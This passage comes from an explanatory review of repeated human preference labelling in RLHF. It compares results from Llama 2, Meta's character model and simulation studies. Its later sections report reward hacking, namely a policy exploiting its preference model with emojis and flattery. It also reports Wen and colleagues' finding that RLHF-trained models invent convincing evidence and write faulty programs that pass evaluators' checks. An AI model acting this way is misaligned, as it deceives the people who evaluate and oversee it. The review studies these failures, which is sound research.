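Xiong and colleagues also ran a simulation with a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Offline DPO on about 77,000 comparisons reached a gold score of 2.15. Starting with 25,000 of those comparisons and collecting 52,000 more over three rounds raised the score to 2.67. A third method scored 2.59 without fresh labels by training a PM on the fixed comparisons and using it to label new responses for the policy to learn from. Ordinary RLHF also trains the policy on its own responses using a PM's scores, so 2.59 may be a fairer baseline for Anthropic's method than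 2.15. Against that baseline, fresh labels added only 0.08. Results from DPO may therefore exaggerate how much a developer who already uses a PM would gain from collecting new comparisons.

### What simulated raters leave out

Gold models make it too easy to judge the best responses. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the winner, even when the scores were almost identical. A choice between two excellent responses was therefore as reliable as a choice between a good one and a terrible one. If people's choices between excellent responses are closer to random, these simulations overstate the value of fresh comparisons. Asghari and colleagues used a more realistic method. They picked each winner at random, with probabilities based on the gap between the two scores, so two responses with nearly equal scores had nearly equal chances of winning.

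Even then, every choice came from one fixed set of preferences. A gold model doesn't reproduce how human raters tire after a long conversation or improve with practice, and it can't represent two groups of people who want different things from an assistant. Random choices can simulate careless mistakes, but not disagreements that follow a consistent pattern.

Simulations also can't reveal errors in the gold model's scoring. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, noting that human labellers sometimes choose responses that only appear to be what they want and that the experiments don't capture the difference. For example, a gold model trained on the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers could learn to reward the broken links that they often failed to notice, and a policy that invented more of these links would then score higher in the simulation.

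## Repeated human labelling at other developers

The fullest public record of repeated human labelling is *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta trained a chat model. Raters wrote a prompt, saw responses from two different versions of the model, picked one and said how strongly they preferred it. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The batches covered helpfulness and safety, and Meta trained a separate preference model (PM) for each of the two.

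Meta refreshed its comparison data for much the same reason as Anthropic. Touvron and colleagues wrote that a PM's accuracy can quickly degrade if it isn't trained on responses from the new policy, so they gathered comparisons with the latest models before each round of training. But they cited earlier work for this claim and didn't report measuring the drop themselves. An easy way to measure it would have been to test the previous week's PM on the current week's comparisons.

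"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" (Meta, 2023) found that preference models became more accurate as they trained on more of the weekly batches of human comparisons, and accuracy hadn't levelled off by the last batch. But each batch made the training data larger as well as more recent, so the improvement may have come from volume alone.

The policies also improved from version to version. The final version had a win rate of more than 60% against ChatGPT when GPT-4 judged the responses. Human raters, on a different set of prompts, rated the two about equal, with Meta's largest model winning 36% of comparisons and tying 31.5%.

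It's impossible to tell how much of this progress came from the newer responses. The last batch was 45 times the size of the first, raters grew more familiar with the task, Meta moved them from simple prompts to complex ones, and the training algorithm changed late in the project. Only a matched run on responses from an early model could have separated the effect of the newer responses from the effects of these other changes.

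Up to the third version, Meta trained each policy only on high-scoring responses from the version before it, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem, but they give no figures. Each version started again from the base model, so the weakness probably passed from one version to the next through the training responses.

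### Why average accuracy can fall while a preference model improves

Touvron and colleagues broke down the final helpfulness PM's accuracy by how strongly raters preferred their choice. The table shows those accuracies beside two invented batches, which illustrate how average accuracy changes when close choices become more common.

| Strength of preference | PM's accuracy | Share of an early batch (invented) | Share of a late batch (invented) |
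| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 30% |
| Average accuracy | | 67.9% | 62.7% |

The same PM scores five points lower on the late batch because the test is harder. Even if retraining raised its accuracy by three points in every row, its average on the late batch would be 65.7%, still below the early figure. The share of near-ties also rose sharply in Meta's real batches over the 14 weeks, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to better models giving raters two equally good responses. The fall in Anthropic's accuracy from 74% on base data to 67% on online data could have the same cause. The two companies' averages aren't comparable, because Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and Meta kept them.

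An accuracy of 54.7% on near-ties is little better than guessing. Raters also agree with one another less about similar responses, so some of the errors come from the labels and more training won't remove them. When Meta changed the training objective to push scores further apart for pairs where raters strongly preferred one response, accuracy on those pairs rose from 79.1% to as much as 80.7%, but accuracy on near-ties stayed between 54.3% and 55.0%.

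Touvron and colleagues argue that reward model accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. If they're right, choices between two excellent responses matter less than Anthropic thought. But they didn't test their claim, and it is in tension with Zhang and colleagues' theoretical result that errors on the best responses do the most damage.

### Accuracy before and after each refresh

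Meta later published the measurement missing from the Llama 2 paper. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta built between January 2024 and April 2025 for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters picked the more engaging of two responses, either after reading an existing conversation or while chatting with the character themselves. In late 2024, Meta repeatedly added a new batch of comparisons and retrained the PM on all the data so far.

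| New batch | Existing conversations: previous PM | Existing conversations: retrained PM | Live chats: previous PM | Live chats: retrained PM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The previous PM's accuracy was close to chance on new live chats, and retraining raised accuracy by about 12 to 17 points across the table. The retrained PMs' larger volume of data probably explains little of this gain, because more data helped much less on the September batch, which every PM had trained on. There, three further rounds of data raised accuracy only from 72.5% to 74.2% for existing conversations and from 60.8% to 64.4% for live chats.

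This is the most direct evidence so far that PMs trained on human choices go out of date and that fresh comparisons restore their accuracy. It's less clear that better policies caused the decline. If new responses were getting steadily harder for an old PM to judge, the September PM should have done worse on each later batch. Instead it scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on existing conversations, so it was about as bad after one month as after three. Each batch may have had different characters, new product features or different ways of generating the alternative responses.

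This pattern would also appear if Meta had tested the retrained PMs on comparisons from their training data, and Nie and colleagues don't explicitly rule this out. They also don't give separate figures for pairs of excellent responses, where Anthropic expected fresh data to help most.

Label noise can also hide a PM's progress. In a separate experiment, three raters judged each pair, and Nie and colleagues trained a PM on the pairs where all three agreed. Measured against the choice of one randomly selected rater, the PM's accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training, but on pairs where all three raters agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

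Anthropic's matched comparison of old and mixed data did not control for the prompts. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a live test, the newer prompts increased engagement among active users by 10.6%. This makes it more likely that the prompts contributed to Anthropic's result.

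### Over-optimisation after eleven versions

Touvron and colleagues checked for over-optimisation by comparing their PM's scores with those of a more general PM. They saw no divergence and suggested that repeated updates might be preventing it. The twelfth version of Meta's character model shows that updates aren't enough to prevent over-optimisation. In comparisons with the previous version, it won 70.7% of the PM's judgements on user conversations but 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

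This version also used far too many emojis. Meta found the fault by counting emojis and watching what users did, as well as by collecting new comparisons. It then changed its rating guidelines and training data, and the next three versions used fewer emojis and did better with users. The team now tries to keep the PM's win rate for a new version below 65%, because a higher rate suggests that the policy is exploiting the PM.

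Live tests also avoid a weakness of Anthropic's evaluation, in which the same pool of workers supplied the training data and judged the results. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement. But these results don't show how much the fresh comparisons contributed to helpfulness, because Meta was also adding features such as image generation, and an engaging character isn't necessarily a helpful one.

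### Human comparisons beside other kinds of feedback

It's hard to tell how many developers still run such rounds. As of 2026, Lambert describes vendors delivering human comparisons in weekly batches, with a typical contract lasting about six weeks. Many new teams avoid the expense by using another model's preferences or a ready-made PM. In mathematics and some instruction-following tasks, software can check answers and produce preferences automatically. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that the need for comparisons of a model's own recent responses is "not well documented".

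Meta's character model shows why some developers still pay for human comparisons. No program can check whether a conversation is engaging. Meta trained models to predict user signals such as a thumbs-up, but found the predictions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a policy trained on that signal could learn to flatter. Meta used the predictions only to help select training examples, and raters' comparisons remained the main reward.

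### Errors that raters miss

Bai and colleagues gave an example, from their test against professional writers, of an error that fresh comparisons would probably not correct. Asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the online assistant wrote a fluent answer with small mistakes that most readers wouldn't catch without a reference book. The researchers warned that once errors become subtle enough, training will no longer penalise them properly.

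Their PMs could make the same kind of mistake. They strongly preferred a polished account of US presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, over an admission of not knowing. Anthropic researchers wrote both responses, so the false one was probably unlike anything in the PMs' training data.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. It was trained against either a preference model built for that task or a general one built from public votes on chatbots. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which were meant to imitate how people check code. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether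 each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific PM | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general PM | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which problems it could solve. The models became barely more accurate overall, but they got better at inventing plausible evidence and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

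Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The code cut the passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, the policy didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The PMs weren't given the passages. The policy could therefore raise its score mainly by sounding convincing. When they reran the version with the general PM, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the PM the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people.

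Wen and colleagues' question-answering figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, where a policy can often raise its score by answering correctly. They're more informative about what happens when the reward can't distinguish a correct answer from a plausible one, which is close to the situation Bai and colleagues warned about. The programming result doesn't depend on the missing passages, but the code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, and the reward came from tests instead of human choices.

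Wen and colleagues ran only one round of RLHF, so they didn't test whether fresh labels would have helped. Their results suggest how fresh labels could fail. Before the model was trained against the general PM, evaluators rejected slightly more than half of its wrong answers, and a new PM could have learned from those judgements to score such answers lower. After training, evaluators approved 70% of the model's wrong answers, so a new PM trained on these judgements would probably learn to reward the errors.

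More labels help when raters make independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not when most raters make the same mistake. If 70% of raters preferred the wrong one of two responses, a perfectly calibrated PM would score it about 0.85 points higher, and ten times as many labels would only make that estimate more precise. Retraining every week wouldn't change this unless the raters also had more time, better tools or another source of information. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.
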